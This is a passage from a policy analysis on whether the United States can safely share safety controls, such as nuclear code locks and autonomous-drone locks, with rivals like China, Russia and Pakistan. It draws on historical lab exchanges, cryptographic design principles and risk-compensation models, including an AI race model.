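Spying accusations ended the exchanges in 1999. A committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had leaked missile technology to China. In October 1998 it widened the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had details of the W88, an advanced warhead for submarine missiles. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

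The committee was partly right. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of central intelligence, agreed that China had obtained secret warhead information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its later weapons development. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Scholars at Stanford University said that some of the committee's important facts were wrong and some of its conclusions unwarranted.

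None of this showed that the exchanges had leaked the secrets. The main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Hecker, who is not a neutral source because he ran the laboratory for most of the 1990s, writes that nobody has since proved the spying allegations against it. The Jeremiah panel had warned against ending scientific contacts, because they might be valuable for safety, command and control, and non-proliferation. Congress and the administration ignored that advice, and China cut off its own contacts with the DOE laboratories.

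An attempt to restart the exchanges failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, wanted the Americans to state that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who headed the nuclear weapons agency within DOE, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian had a personal reason to insist, because many Chinese people believed the Cox report, and the scientists who had built the country's weapons found that even friends and relatives now thought they had stolen them.

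Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the subject was still sensitive. In July 2026, American and Chinese experts met near Beijing to discuss nuclear security, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped host the meeting, said that rivalry had derailed official engagement.

Meanwhile, China made progress without American help. In July 1996 it tested a device containing insensitive explosive, which is much less likely to go off in an accident. Hecker and his colleagues thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with locks, and Russian and Chinese weapons institutes had been working together since about 1992. If Russia did help, the American refusal protected American secrets without leaving Chinese weapons unlocked.

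### Guards and helicopters for Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that militants, or officers who sympathised with them, might get hold of one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle to sharing controls with Pakistan than it had been with China, because Pakistan had tested its first bomb three decades too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

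The United States spent about $100 million over about six years to help Pakistan protect its nuclear arsenal, so part of the spending came after 2003, when Ding's case ends. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, detectors for nuclear material and training. None of this equipment required an American engineer to look inside a Pakistani warhead. It would help guards stop a raid on a depot but would do little about an officer who already had access to the weapons.

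Some American experts wanted to offer locks too. Others objected, as they had with China, that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis had their own doubts, including a fear of hidden American switches, and were determined to reveal as little as possible about where they kept their weapons and how the weapons worked. Unlike the Russians, they had no long history of joint projects with American weapons scientists that might have eased these worries. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have code locks designed in Pakistan, but outsiders cannot check this.

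### Counting warheads in Russia

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia inherited an enormous nuclear arsenal and could barely pay the people who looked after it. Trains were carrying warheads from the other former republics to Russian depots. The United States feared theft and was willing to pay for better security.

Scientists on both sides had already worked together in 1988, when American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Working together on an unfamiliar and difficult job quickly made their contacts professional, according to PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation*. The directors of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992. In 1994 the governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, which gave the laboratories a legal basis for joint work on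 warheads.

A Russian participant quoted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) remembered that both sides soon understood which boundaries they must not cross, and could not recall anyone trying to abuse the other side's trust. People who contribute to the history of a programme they enjoyed are likely to describe it favourably. Still, Hecker heard nothing comparable from the Chinese side after 1999.

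The Russians used the agreement to build their own equipment. In the TOBOS project, engineers at VNIIA, a Moscow institute, developed an automated system to monitor and count warheads. Pregenzer (2011), in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, reports that they used only Russian technology. They also built a facility that simulated storage and transport, and evaluated the design and test results with specialists from Sandia. The institute's engineers described the transport work in *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* (2005).

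This arrangement dealt with several fears. Russia did not have to put American electronics next to its warheads. The system monitored containers, so the Americans could help without learning how the warheads inside worked. Both sides could share know-how while studying test results together, which is the kind of contact Ding thinks complex controls require. The work resembled negative guidance, since the Russians designed and the Americans commented, but it took place under a signed agreement.

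Russia also contributed ideas and expertise to the exchange. The idea for one joint project, a container that can withstand an explosion, came from a Russian laboratory in 1994. The Pentagon also paid the same laboratory for a book on the safety of nuclear weapons in Russia, according to Afanasiev's *Summary of RFNC-VNIIEF Joint Nuclear Safety Projects*.

Pregenzer writes that the agreement expired in 2005, while Ding follows the case to 2007. Some work continued after that, but the monitoring project ended just before a planned end-to-end test in December 2008. So the Americans never saw a complete trial of the system, and it is unclear how widely Russia used it.

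| | Soviet Union, 1961–63 | China, 1990–99 | Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Russia, 1994–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American motive | Prevent an unauthorised launch at the United States or its allies | Secure weapons in a country with recent unrest; limit proliferation | Keep weapons from militants and disloyal officers | Prevent theft after the Soviet collapse |
| Technology | Basic idea of a coded lock | Modern locks requested; protection of nuclear material offered | Guards' equipment and training; modern locks considered | Automated monitoring of stored and moving warheads |
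| Channel | Public speech, briefings, Pugwash | Visits and workshops between laboratories | Secret government aid | Laboratories working under a signed agreement |
| Main obstacle | Secrecy about circuits | Fear of espionage, then the Cox report | Treaty, secrecy on both sides, little shared history | Secrecy about warheads; later, expiry of the agreement |
| Result | Idea passed on; effect unknown | No American locks; some work on nuclear material | About $100 million in simpler aid; no advanced locks | Russian-built system, jointly evaluated |

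### Technology or politics?

The Soviet case is the best evidence for Ding's explanation. The Americans told the Soviet Union about locks in 1962 but refused China in 1994, when the United States and China were trading heavily and their scientists were visiting each other. If good relations were necessary for sharing, the Americans should have shared more with China. What each country would have received helps explain this, because a speech about locks is much easier to give than a lock that fits inside a warhead.

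But the same difference makes the comparison less convincing. By the 1990s the idea of a coded lock had been public for three decades, so China didn't need to be told about it. The Soviet Union never received what China was asking for. Kennedy almost certainly would not have sent American engineers to work on Soviet warheads, which would have been the comparable form of help.

Complexity is also hard to separate from secrecy. A modern lock is built into the warhead, which makes it complex and also means that it reveals how the warhead works. American officials who kept locks from China and Pakistan worried about revealing too much, and that worry would have been reasonable even if everyone had trusted one another and the engineers could have written down everything they knew. TOBOS partly separates the two explanations, because the monitoring system was complex but sat outside the warhead.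 The Americans shared their expertise on it, which suggests that complexity alone doesn't prevent sharing. Ding could fairly reply that the trust built up since 1988 made this possible. TOBOS was also not a lock, so it doesn't prove that the United States can safely help a rival with one.

Politics explains more of the Chinese case than Ding's theory does alone. Hecker says the scientists got on well almost immediately, but officials in Washington narrowed the programme. A congressional report then ended it. Hecker's experience also supports part of the theory, though. He and his colleagues expected joint work on ordinary science to create enough trust for later work on warhead security, but the restrictions removed that first step.

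CNA (2023), an American research organisation, lists political conditions for nuclear cooperation between rivals. It advises looking for areas in which neither side gains much more than the other, and gives nuclear safety and security as good historical examples. This condition was hard to meet with China from the start. As Hecker points out, the United States had conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so the Chinese had more to learn. The Russians had conducted 715 and dealt with the Americans as equals.

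The law usually restricted sharing less than officials suggested. U.S. officials found a way around it for France and signed a new agreement for Russia, but told China that the treaty was an obstacle. A government that wants to help can often find a legal route, though this was harder with Pakistan.

A country that keeps warheads ready to fire needs built-in locks more than one that stores warheads apart from their missiles. China mostly stored them apart in the 1990s, and Pakistan reportedly did too, which may have made refusing to share locks seem less dangerous to US officials. But this practice does not explain why China asked for locks, unless its scientists expected to keep more weapons ready in future.

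Politics seems to have determined whether the two sides could meet, and the technology how closely they then had to work together. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson for AI, that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, but warns that technical help might also advance Chinese AI.

These four cases cannot settle the matter because they differ in at least five ways that could each explain the outcome: the technology, the trust between scientists, the politics, the law and the recipient's nuclear posture. Documents and interviews can show what reasons officials gave at the time, which is more informative than comparing outcomes alone, but they are less good at showing which reason would have been enough by itself. The cases do establish that rivals can share some controls even when relations are terrible,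 and that friendly relations between scientists are not enough to make sharing happen.

### Did it prevent anything?

Nobody knows whether sharing nuclear controls has ever prevented an unauthorised explosion. No such explosion is known to have happened in any country, including those that got no American help.

The absence of an unauthorised nuclear detonation in Pakistan is weaker evidence than it seems that American aid reduced the risk. Suppose the chance of a detonation was 1 in 500 each year without the aid and 1 in 1,000 with it, and that the aid did not make Pakistan's commanders less careful. Halving the risk would be an excellent return on $100 million, yet it would raise the chance of 25 years without a detonation only from about 95% to 98%.

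Near misses would be more informative, but governments rarely disclose them. The best-known test of Soviet controls came in August 1991, when the leaders of a coup held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his villa in Crimea for three days and cut him off from the system for authorising a nuclear launch. Nobody launched a nuclear weapon. Soviet locks may have helped prevent a launch, but so may the many officers who stood between the plotters and any warhead, and there is no sign that the plotters wanted to use one. Even if the locks helped, crediting the United States would still require evidence that Soviet engineers built them because of what the Americans told them in the early 1960s.

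## What could be shared without giving away secrets or military performance?

The United States could explain a two-person rule or a well-designed code lock to Russia or China while giving up almost nothing. Sharing its methods for testing recognition software, however, would help a rival's drones hit more American vehicles. Most other controls fall between these two cases, and three tests help to sort them.

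A control fails the performance test, which comes from the commission's endnote 32, if it makes the recipient's weapons significantly more effective in combat. It fails the exposure test if knowing about it helps an adversary unlock, deceive or avoid American weapons. It fails the contact test if engineers from the two countries would have to work closely together to share it. The contact test is based on Ding's nuclear cases, in which a speech could convey the idea of a coded lock but not how to build one into a warhead.

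*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four similar risks. Joint safety research could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help one rival in particular, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The three tests do not cover back doors, which need a separate check whenever two countries write code or build hardware together.

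The risk of giving away secrets also depends on how much detail the United States shares. It could recommend a wire mesh that detects drilling, for example, but not reveal where the wires run in its own drones.

### Public designs and secret keys

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to use ciphers that would stay secure even if the enemy captured the equipment but not the key. An army can replace a lost key quickly, but replacing the locks in 10,000 drones could take years. The advice suits loitering munitions particularly well, because some will crash in enemy territory and the enemy will learn how their locks work.

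The United States chose its main encryption standard, AES, on this principle. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose a cipher, and published the candidates so anyone could try to break them. Two Belgians won, and in 2003 the National Security Agency approved their cipher for top-secret information. Russian and Chinese engineers know every step of it, but even with the shortest key AES allows, a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

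A secret design may be weaker because fewer people have looked for mistakes in it. The chip maker NXP put a secret cipher in its Mifare Classic cards, which people around the world used to open doors and pay fares. In 2007 and 2008, researchers worked out the cipher, partly by photographing the chip under a microscope, and found it so weak that they could clone cards.

American agencies still keep some military ciphers secret as an extra obstacle. This is reasonable for weapons that nobody intends to share. But if the United States wants the option of sharing a lock, it has to start with a design it can safely publish.

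### What a public design leaves out

Publishing a design is safe only if the finished lock has no flaws that the design helps an enemy find. For example, suppose a drone accepts a six-digit code and allows ten tries. If a hurried programmer made it compare the digits from left to right and stop at the first wrong one, it would take slightly longer to reject a guess that begins with more correct digits.

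Anyone who can time the reply can find the code one digit at a time. Each wrong guess rules out one value for the current digit, so he needs at most 55 guesses, and 28 on average, instead of up to a million. Within ten tries he can find 5,005 of the million possible codes, which raises his chance of unlocking the drone from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200.

A simple fix is to make the drone check all six digits before it replies. The published design would not reveal the mistake, but a copy of the program might, so the United States could share the design and keep the program secret. It could also warn other countries about this kind of flaw, preferably after repairing its own drones.

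Hardware can have flaws of its own. In 2017 researchers found that chips from the German company Infineon generated some encryption keys that an attacker could work out. The underlying mathematics was sound, and the chips had passed official security evaluations. Estonia, which used the chips in its national identity cards, had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards.

If the United States, Russia and China all bought their lock chips from one supplier, the same flaw could unlock weapons in all three arsenals. The first country to find it would have a strong reason to keep it secret. It would be safer for each country to make its own chips to a common standard. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a similar approach to protecting AI models, and point to international cryptographic standards, which countries share while keeping their own secure implementations. They warn that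 the work must not reveal weaknesses in systems already in use.

A published standard can also contain a back door. In 2006 NIST issued a random number generator that the National Security Agency had promoted. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain numbers in the standard might be able to predict the generator's output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, seven years after that warning. To guard against back doors, Bucknall and colleagues propose developing shared tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. That would probably help, but weapons could still rely on a suspect standard for years if withdrawing it took as long.

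### Why testing methods are harder to share

Better testing would give Russia much the same advantage as better recognition software. Suppose a Russian network finds 80% of armoured vehicles when set to wrongly flag 1% of buses as targets, the most its commanders will tolerate. American testers then explain which kinds of picture confuse it, and after retraining it flags only 0.5% of buses.

The Americans would have no say in how cautious Russian commanders made the network. The commanders could keep the setting and spare half the buses they would otherwise have hit. They could also make the network less cautious until it again flags 1% of buses, and it might then find 88% of armoured vehicles.

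The same advice would fail the exposure test if American networks have similar weaknesses. With a list of the decoys and weather conditions that fool those networks, an enemy would know how to hide a tank. Even a list of the tests without the results would show which tricks American engineers had thought of.

Bucknall and colleagues find a related problem with tests of civilian AI. To measure the most a system can do, testers develop ways to improve its performance, and developers can use the same methods to improve their products. For example, asking language models to think step by step improves their results on many tasks. Developers can also use a numerical score for a dangerous ability as a target.

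A requirement to test is much safer to share. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and calls for concrete safety standards and oversight to support principles such as reliability testing. For autonomous weapons, a standard might require a trial on 3,000 varied civilian vehicles without one false target. The statistics behind such a trial are known everywhere, and sharing them would not help anyone build a better network. But each country would choose its own test vehicles, so a government could make the trial easier by choosing vehicles that are easy to tell apart from military targets.

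### From a speech to a delivered lock

The United States can share a single control, such as the drone's code lock, in several ways, each of which generally reveals more than the one before.

A public statement would reveal the least. An official could announce that American loitering munitions require a token and a code, and that each drone has its own key. Enemies would learn this anyway from the first drone they captured. Other governments would learn that the Americans consider such a lock practical, which is roughly what the Soviet Union learned in 1962.

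An open standard also gives engineers the details they need to build a compatible lock: the minimum length of the key, the messages that the drone and token exchange, and what happens after the tenth wrong code. But governments can misuse standards. World Trade Organization rules require governments to use international standards in place of national ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this has helped China justify making foreign companies operating there follow telecommunications standards that Chinese interests largely pushed through. They regard such misuse as the exception.

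The Americans could add a procedure for testing the lock. Testers might enter wrong codes, cut the power halfway through a check, chill the drone to minus 30 degrees and time its replies. These tests would help a recipient find mistakes that the standard doesn't prevent. The procedure would also reveal which attacks American engineers take seriously, so it should include only attacks that American locks already withstand.

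Incident data can be even more useful, because they include failures that nobody predicted. A hypothetical report might show that American locks refused 12 of 400 authorised launches, nine of them because salt air had corroded the contacts on the tokens. Any navy would want to know this, but so would an enemy planning an attack at sea. The United States could replace the contacts before sharing the report, and leave out the unit and the location. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that countries first agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, and who receives which details. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss failures that armies keep secret.

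With negative guidance, specialists would talk to each other instead of exchanging documents. The Russians would have to describe a lock that protects real weapons to the country most interested in opening it. If the American specialists said "no" to one step, they could reveal that they know how to attack the lock.

In joint development, engineers see how their counterparts solve problems as well as the solutions they reach. They may also be able to plant a back door. The Russian warhead-monitoring project avoided some of these risks because the Russians built the equipment themselves.

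Supplying finished equipment requires less discussion than developing it jointly, but the recipient can take it apart. If American weapons contained the same lock chip, a foreign laboratory could learn how to defeat their locks by studying the one it was given. The danger is much smaller for products already on the open market, such as ordinary sensors for a depot fence.

An open standard provides most of the benefit of sharing a code lock. Incident data could give the recipient information that it cannot easily work out alone. More revealing forms of sharing would make sense only for controls that engineers cannot describe adequately on paper, and the United States usually has the most reason to keep those controls secret.

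### How much technical cooperation is safe?

RAND recommended in January 2025 that the United States keep mainly to non-technical subjects with China. Its commentary is about AI in general, but it lists crises caused by failures of autonomous military systems among the risks that might require cooperation.

RAND worries most that research meant to make AI safer often makes it more capable too. Developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and the same technique can instil American values or those of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of how well a system can hack could help its developer train it to hack better. In a few cases, research into the inner workings of neural networks has inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially useful to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

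RAND therefore favors discussing risk-management protocols, thresholds at which a system becomes more worrying, and incident reporting. Americans might also learn from China, since all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. Those regulations cover civilian services, so they are only a rough guide to reporting accidents with secret weapons.

One objection to withholding methods is that China's researchers will discover most of them themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true but replies that even a few months' lead could be valuable. That is a good reason to keep a new testing method secret, but not much of a reason to withhold a code lock, because banks in Moscow and Beijing have used the necessary cryptography for decades.

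Bucknall and colleagues are more open to technical work. They compare four areas of cooperation and consider two less challenging: protocols, and methods for verifying claims about an AI system. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification can be limited to facts that the parties have agreed to disclose, as under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights only with certified sensors of a set resolution. Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, and methods for evaluating AI carry more risk, although Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against all cooperation on them.

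For autonomous weapons, cooperating on protocols looks considerably safer than cooperating on verification. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who checks a data centre may see more than its owner intended. Similarly, an inspector who reads a drone's flight log could learn how it searches, when it stops and what it attacks. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess weapons specifically, and they left the benefits of cooperation to later research.

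RAND and Bucknall and colleagues agree on protocols and incident reporting, but they are not fully independent, because two of the Bucknall paper's 22 authors worked at RAND. Their agreement is still persuasive because the argument is simple. A government can compare procedures with other states without handing over the technology those procedures cover.

Existing contacts would make even a written standard easier to explain. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers publish together more than researchers from any other two countries. Few academics know how a weapon's lock works, but nuclear specialists have more relevant experience. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and dealt partly with protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The unofficial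 dialogue that NTI helps to run has met several times since 2018, most recently at a nuclear security centre that the two governments opened together a decade ago. Contacts like these could be enough to discuss a standard for locks, but they are far from allowing engineers to inspect each other's weapons.

### A permissive action link for AI?

Jason Matheny has called for a permissive action link for AI. He was a member of the commission and the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, *AI, War Games and the Challenge of China*). He later led technology and national security policy in the Biden White House and became chief executive of RAND (Schneider, *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*).

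The idea is appealing but harder to apply to general AI systems. A nuclear lock has to prevent only one event, detonation. A general AI system may answer millions of requests, many harmless and some dangerous, and has no single circuit that a lock could interrupt. RAND's point about safety research is a further problem. A coded lock doesn't make a nuclear weapon more powerful, but making an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

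Copying also weakens the analogy, because a thief who copies an AI model from its developer's computers gets a working version without a lock. Developers could keep the model encrypted and let only authorised chips run it. Bucknall and colleagues mention such hardware as a subject for shared standards. It would make theft harder but would not stop an authorised user from using the model to cause serious harm.

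An armed drone is much more like a nuclear weapon, because a code check can keep its warhead disconnected whatever the neural network does. Matheny's proposal is therefore most practical for the weapons the commission was discussing, as long as engineers attach the lock to the warhead and don't rely on it to control the AI's behavior.

### Which controls pass?

The table applies the tests to the main controls. "Partly" means the United States could share the principle but should keep some details secret, or that the control has a military drawback officials would have to weigh.

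| Control | Performance | Exposure | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Pass: it slows a launch, if anything | Pass: the rule is already public | Pass: it fits on a page |
| Published code scheme with separate keys | Pass: range and aim stay the same | Pass, while the keys stay secret | Pass: engineers can follow a standard |
| Expiry timer | Pass: it can only stop a launch | Pass: a thief who knows the limit still cannot extend it | Pass: the principle is simple |
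| Limit on self-destruct failures | Pass: it does not improve an attack | Pass: a percentage reveals little | Pass: states have written one for mines |
| Format for tamper-evident logs | Pass: armies already keep logs | Pass, if the records stay private | Pass: a document is enough |
| Signed software and settings | Partly: it also keeps American hackers out | Pass, while the signing key stays secret | Pass: the methods are public |
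| Encrypted recognition model | Partly: it hides the software from American investigators | Pass, while the key stays secret | Pass: the methods are public |
| Area limits with a run-time monitor | Pass: they restrict the weapon | Partly: exact margins help a jammer | Partly: engineers must tune it to each drone |
| Escalation tripwire | Pass: it holds fire back | Partly: an enemy could exploit the pause | Pass: states can agree on the rule in words |
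| Tamper-resistant housing | Partly: it slows American study of captured drones | Fail: details help an enemy open American housings | Fail: much of the skill comes from breaking prototypes |
| Methods for testing recognition models | Fail: they can improve targeting | Fail: they show what fools American networks | Partly: experienced testers know more than they write down |

Encryption is a difficult case. In the Russian drone that struck the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, it would have denied Ukrainian investigators useful intelligence, though it would not have improved the drone's aim. Signed software has a similar drawback, since it could block an American attempt to take over a hostile drone. But the argument for sharing it is stronger, because it also prevents a thief from changing the list of targets.

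The monitor's exact settings should stay secret, because an enemy who knew how long a drone flies without satellite navigation before it aborts its mission would know how long to keep jamming.

A tripwire cannot stay secret in the same way, because each navy needs to know what the other's ships will do. If American ships had to wait for an officer's approval before firing back at an attacker, an enemy could use the delay to launch a second salvo, so governments would have to negotiate the tripwire and all accept the same restriction.

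Five items pass all three tests: the two-person rule, a published code scheme with separate keys, the expiry timer, a limit on self-destruct failures, and the format for tamper-evident logs. The United States could publish all of them without sharing any chips or code. Russian and Chinese engineers could probably implement all five without American help, so the main benefit of sharing would be a common standard and a reason to adopt it.

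## Could better controls make rivals readier to deploy such weapons?

If Russia adds better controls to its autonomous weapons, each weapon will be less likely to fail, but Russian generals may also decide that it is safe to field more of them. Sharing controls reduces the total number of failures only if the failure rate per weapon falls enough to outweigh the growth in the number of weapons.

### Why a rival's accidents matter to Americans

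On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India admitted the launch two days later and eventually dismissed three air force officers for breaking procedure. Pakistan did not retaliate, but if the launch had happened during a crisis, its commanders might have taken the missile for the first of many.

With an autonomous weapon, it may be even harder to tell an accident from an attack. Suppose a Chinese unmanned boat sinks an American patrol vessel and Beijing blames a software fault. The president cannot inspect the software, and the public wants a response. If he retaliates, the two countries could end up fighting over an accident. The same crisis could follow if a mutinous crew or a thief launched the boat.

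China has its own reasons to prevent such failures, but it will probably spend too little on prevention because it bears only part of the harm. If a failure would cost China and the United States $100 million each, China would pay up to $100 million to prevent it, although prevention is worth $200 million to the two countries together. Americans can therefore gain by making good controls cheaper for China, even if they do not care what happens to China.

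Preventing accidents could be very valuable even if few of them lead to war. Suppose rivals' autonomous weapons cause two serious incidents a year, and one incident in 500 starts a war. The chance of at least one war over 25 years is then about 10%, and halving the number of incidents would cut it to about 5%. Nobody knows the real figures, but a published standard for locks costs so little that even a much smaller reduction would justify it, as long as the standard doesn't change how many weapons rivals deploy.

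### From car safety to nuclear readiness

People sometimes take more risks when a safety measure makes each risk smaller, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this had happened with American cars. From the 1960s, federal rules required seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Peltzman found no evidence that the rules had reduced total road deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died, and he concluded that drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously.

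In a later study, published in 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced road deaths overall, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. So risk compensation is possible, but it may not cancel the benefit of every safety measure.

The United States can be compared to the pedestrians in Peltzman's argument. A driver who wears a seat belt is better protected and enjoys driving faster, while pedestrians only get the faster cars. Similarly, a rival with safer weapons benefits from both the added safety and the extra weapons it deploys, and Americans have to face those extra weapons.

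The political scientist Peter Feaver has warned that nuclear locks could make governments readier to deploy their weapons. A government that fears theft or mutiny can store its warheads apart from its missiles, as China and Pakistan reportedly did. If it trusts its locks, it may instead mount the warheads and spread the missiles around the country. The lock makes each weapon harder to misuse, but many more are ready to fire, and leaders have less time to discover that a warning of attack was false.

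American history offers some support for the warning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) recounts that President Eisenhower let commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded, although he knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". Kennedy then ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, and the number of weapons there more than doubled during the 1960s, to about 7,000. NATO's war plans explain most of that growth, but the locks probably made it easier for Congress to accept so many weapons on allied soil.

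Refusing to help has dangers too. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, argued that cutting countries off from nuclear materials makes those that defy the ban more likely to build unsafe arsenals. They used formal models to compare three American responses to a new nuclear state: condemn it, attack it, or help make its weapons safe.

The best response depends on whether American leaders are "purists", who put stopping the spread of weapons first, or "pragmatists", who will accept some spread in exchange for safer weapons. It also depends on the other country's size, its relations with the United States, its tolerance for risk and the stage it has reached. It may have no weapon yet, have one but not have deployed any, be deploying them, or have finished deployment.

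In Feaver and Niou's model of a small enemy such as North Korea, each government tries to influence what the other expects. North Korea wants the United States never to attack, and the United States wants North Korea never to deploy. An early promise of help with safety could undermine the American position by suggesting that Washington has already accepted the weapons. Russia and China are different because they are large nuclear powers, and attacking them to stop a drone programme would be absurd. The United States can therefore only choose whether to help them, and that choice depends heavily on the stage of deployment.

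### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a safer weapon can lead to more failures. A rival deploys *d* units of an autonomous weapon and gains *bd* − *cd*²/2 from them. The rival fills its most important positions first, so the second term makes each additional unit less useful than the one before. Each unit causes *p* serious failures on average, and the rival loses *L* from each failure, so its expected loss is *pLd*.

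One more unit adds about *b* − *cd* to the rival's gain and *pL* to its expected losses. The rival keeps adding units until the two are equal, which gives *d* = (*b* − *pL*)/*c*. It then expects *pd* failures. With *b* = 10, *c* = 1 and *L* = 100, the results are:

| Failures per unit (*p*) | Units deployed (*d*) | Expected failures (*pd*) | Rival's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
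| 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.04 | 6 | 0.24 | 18 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 0.16 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.09 | 40.5 |

Suppose the rival starts at 0.08 failures per unit and American help cuts this to 0.04. The rival then deploys six units instead of two, so expected failures rise from 0.16 to 0.24. If the help cuts the rate to 0.01, the rival deploys nine units and expected failures fall to 0.09.

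Expected failures peak when the failure rate is *b*/2*L*, or 0.05. A rival that starts below that rate will have fewer expected failures after any improvement. One that starts at 0.08 has to get below 0.02, an improvement of more than three quarters, to have fewer than it started with. The worst case is a weapon so unreliable that the rival has not deployed it, because any improvement that persuades the rival to start will raise expected failures from zero.

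The rival gains from every improvement, so Americans could not tell from its enthusiasm for their help whether giving it was good for them. Even at 0.01, when failures have fallen by almost half, Americans face nine units instead of two. That is a serious military disadvantage unless the new weapons replace others that were at least as dangerous.

The example also shows a problem with sharing only locks. Suppose half of the 0.08 failures per unit come from theft and tampering and the other half from malfunctions. A perfect lock would prevent all theft and tampering, but the rival would then deploy six units instead of two, and expected malfunctions would triple from 0.08 to 0.24. The controls that are easiest to share mostly prevent unauthorised use, so they may be only a partial improvement even if they work perfectly.

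### When a partial improvement cannot backfire

Risk compensation can occur only if a rival is able to deploy more weapons and has been holding back for fear of failures. If the rival in the example has only two units and already deploys both, cutting the failure rate from 0.08 to 0.04 lowers expected failures from 0.16 to 0.08. The same is true in the short run if its factories are already at full capacity, although it may build more factories later.

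A rival that cares little about failures is also safer to help. If it counts each failure as a loss of 20 instead of 100, halving the failure rate from 0.08 to 0.04 raises its deployment from 8.4 units to 9.2. Expected failures still fall from about 0.67 to 0.37, because fear of failure was hardly restraining the rival. But such a rival also has less reason to install the controls.

A different value of *c* would change the number of units but not whether an improvement raises or lowers failures. A different kind of cost might change both. For example, if its first failure would embarrass a government much more than its tenth, deployment could jump once the weapon seemed reliable enough. Real ministries also plan purchases years ahead, so they may respond to better locks slowly or not at all.

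### What the published models add

In the worked example, the rival decides alone how many weapons to deploy. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled rivals that respond to each other. Their rivals are teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but they said the same approach could apply to other technology races. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between zero and one, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner that chose a safety of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

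Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. There are *n* teams, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each additional win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), as long as this is no more than 1.

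With two teams, a μ of 1 and the maximum enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%, because each team expects to win less often and so has less to lose by lowering its safety level.

More information can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at about 67% if each also learns the other's. A team has a strong reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close.

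*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model, so the better-placed state usually wins but not always. The race tends to become more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide it. In such a race, knowing each other's capability can lead two closely matched states to cut corners on safety. When luck matters more, this knowledge makes the race safer, partly because a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing.

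This finding is relevant to what the United States shares along with its controls. A report of every failed launch might show how advanced American weapons are and make a closely matched rival hurry, while a published format for tamper-evident logs reveals almost nothing about the weapons' capabilities.

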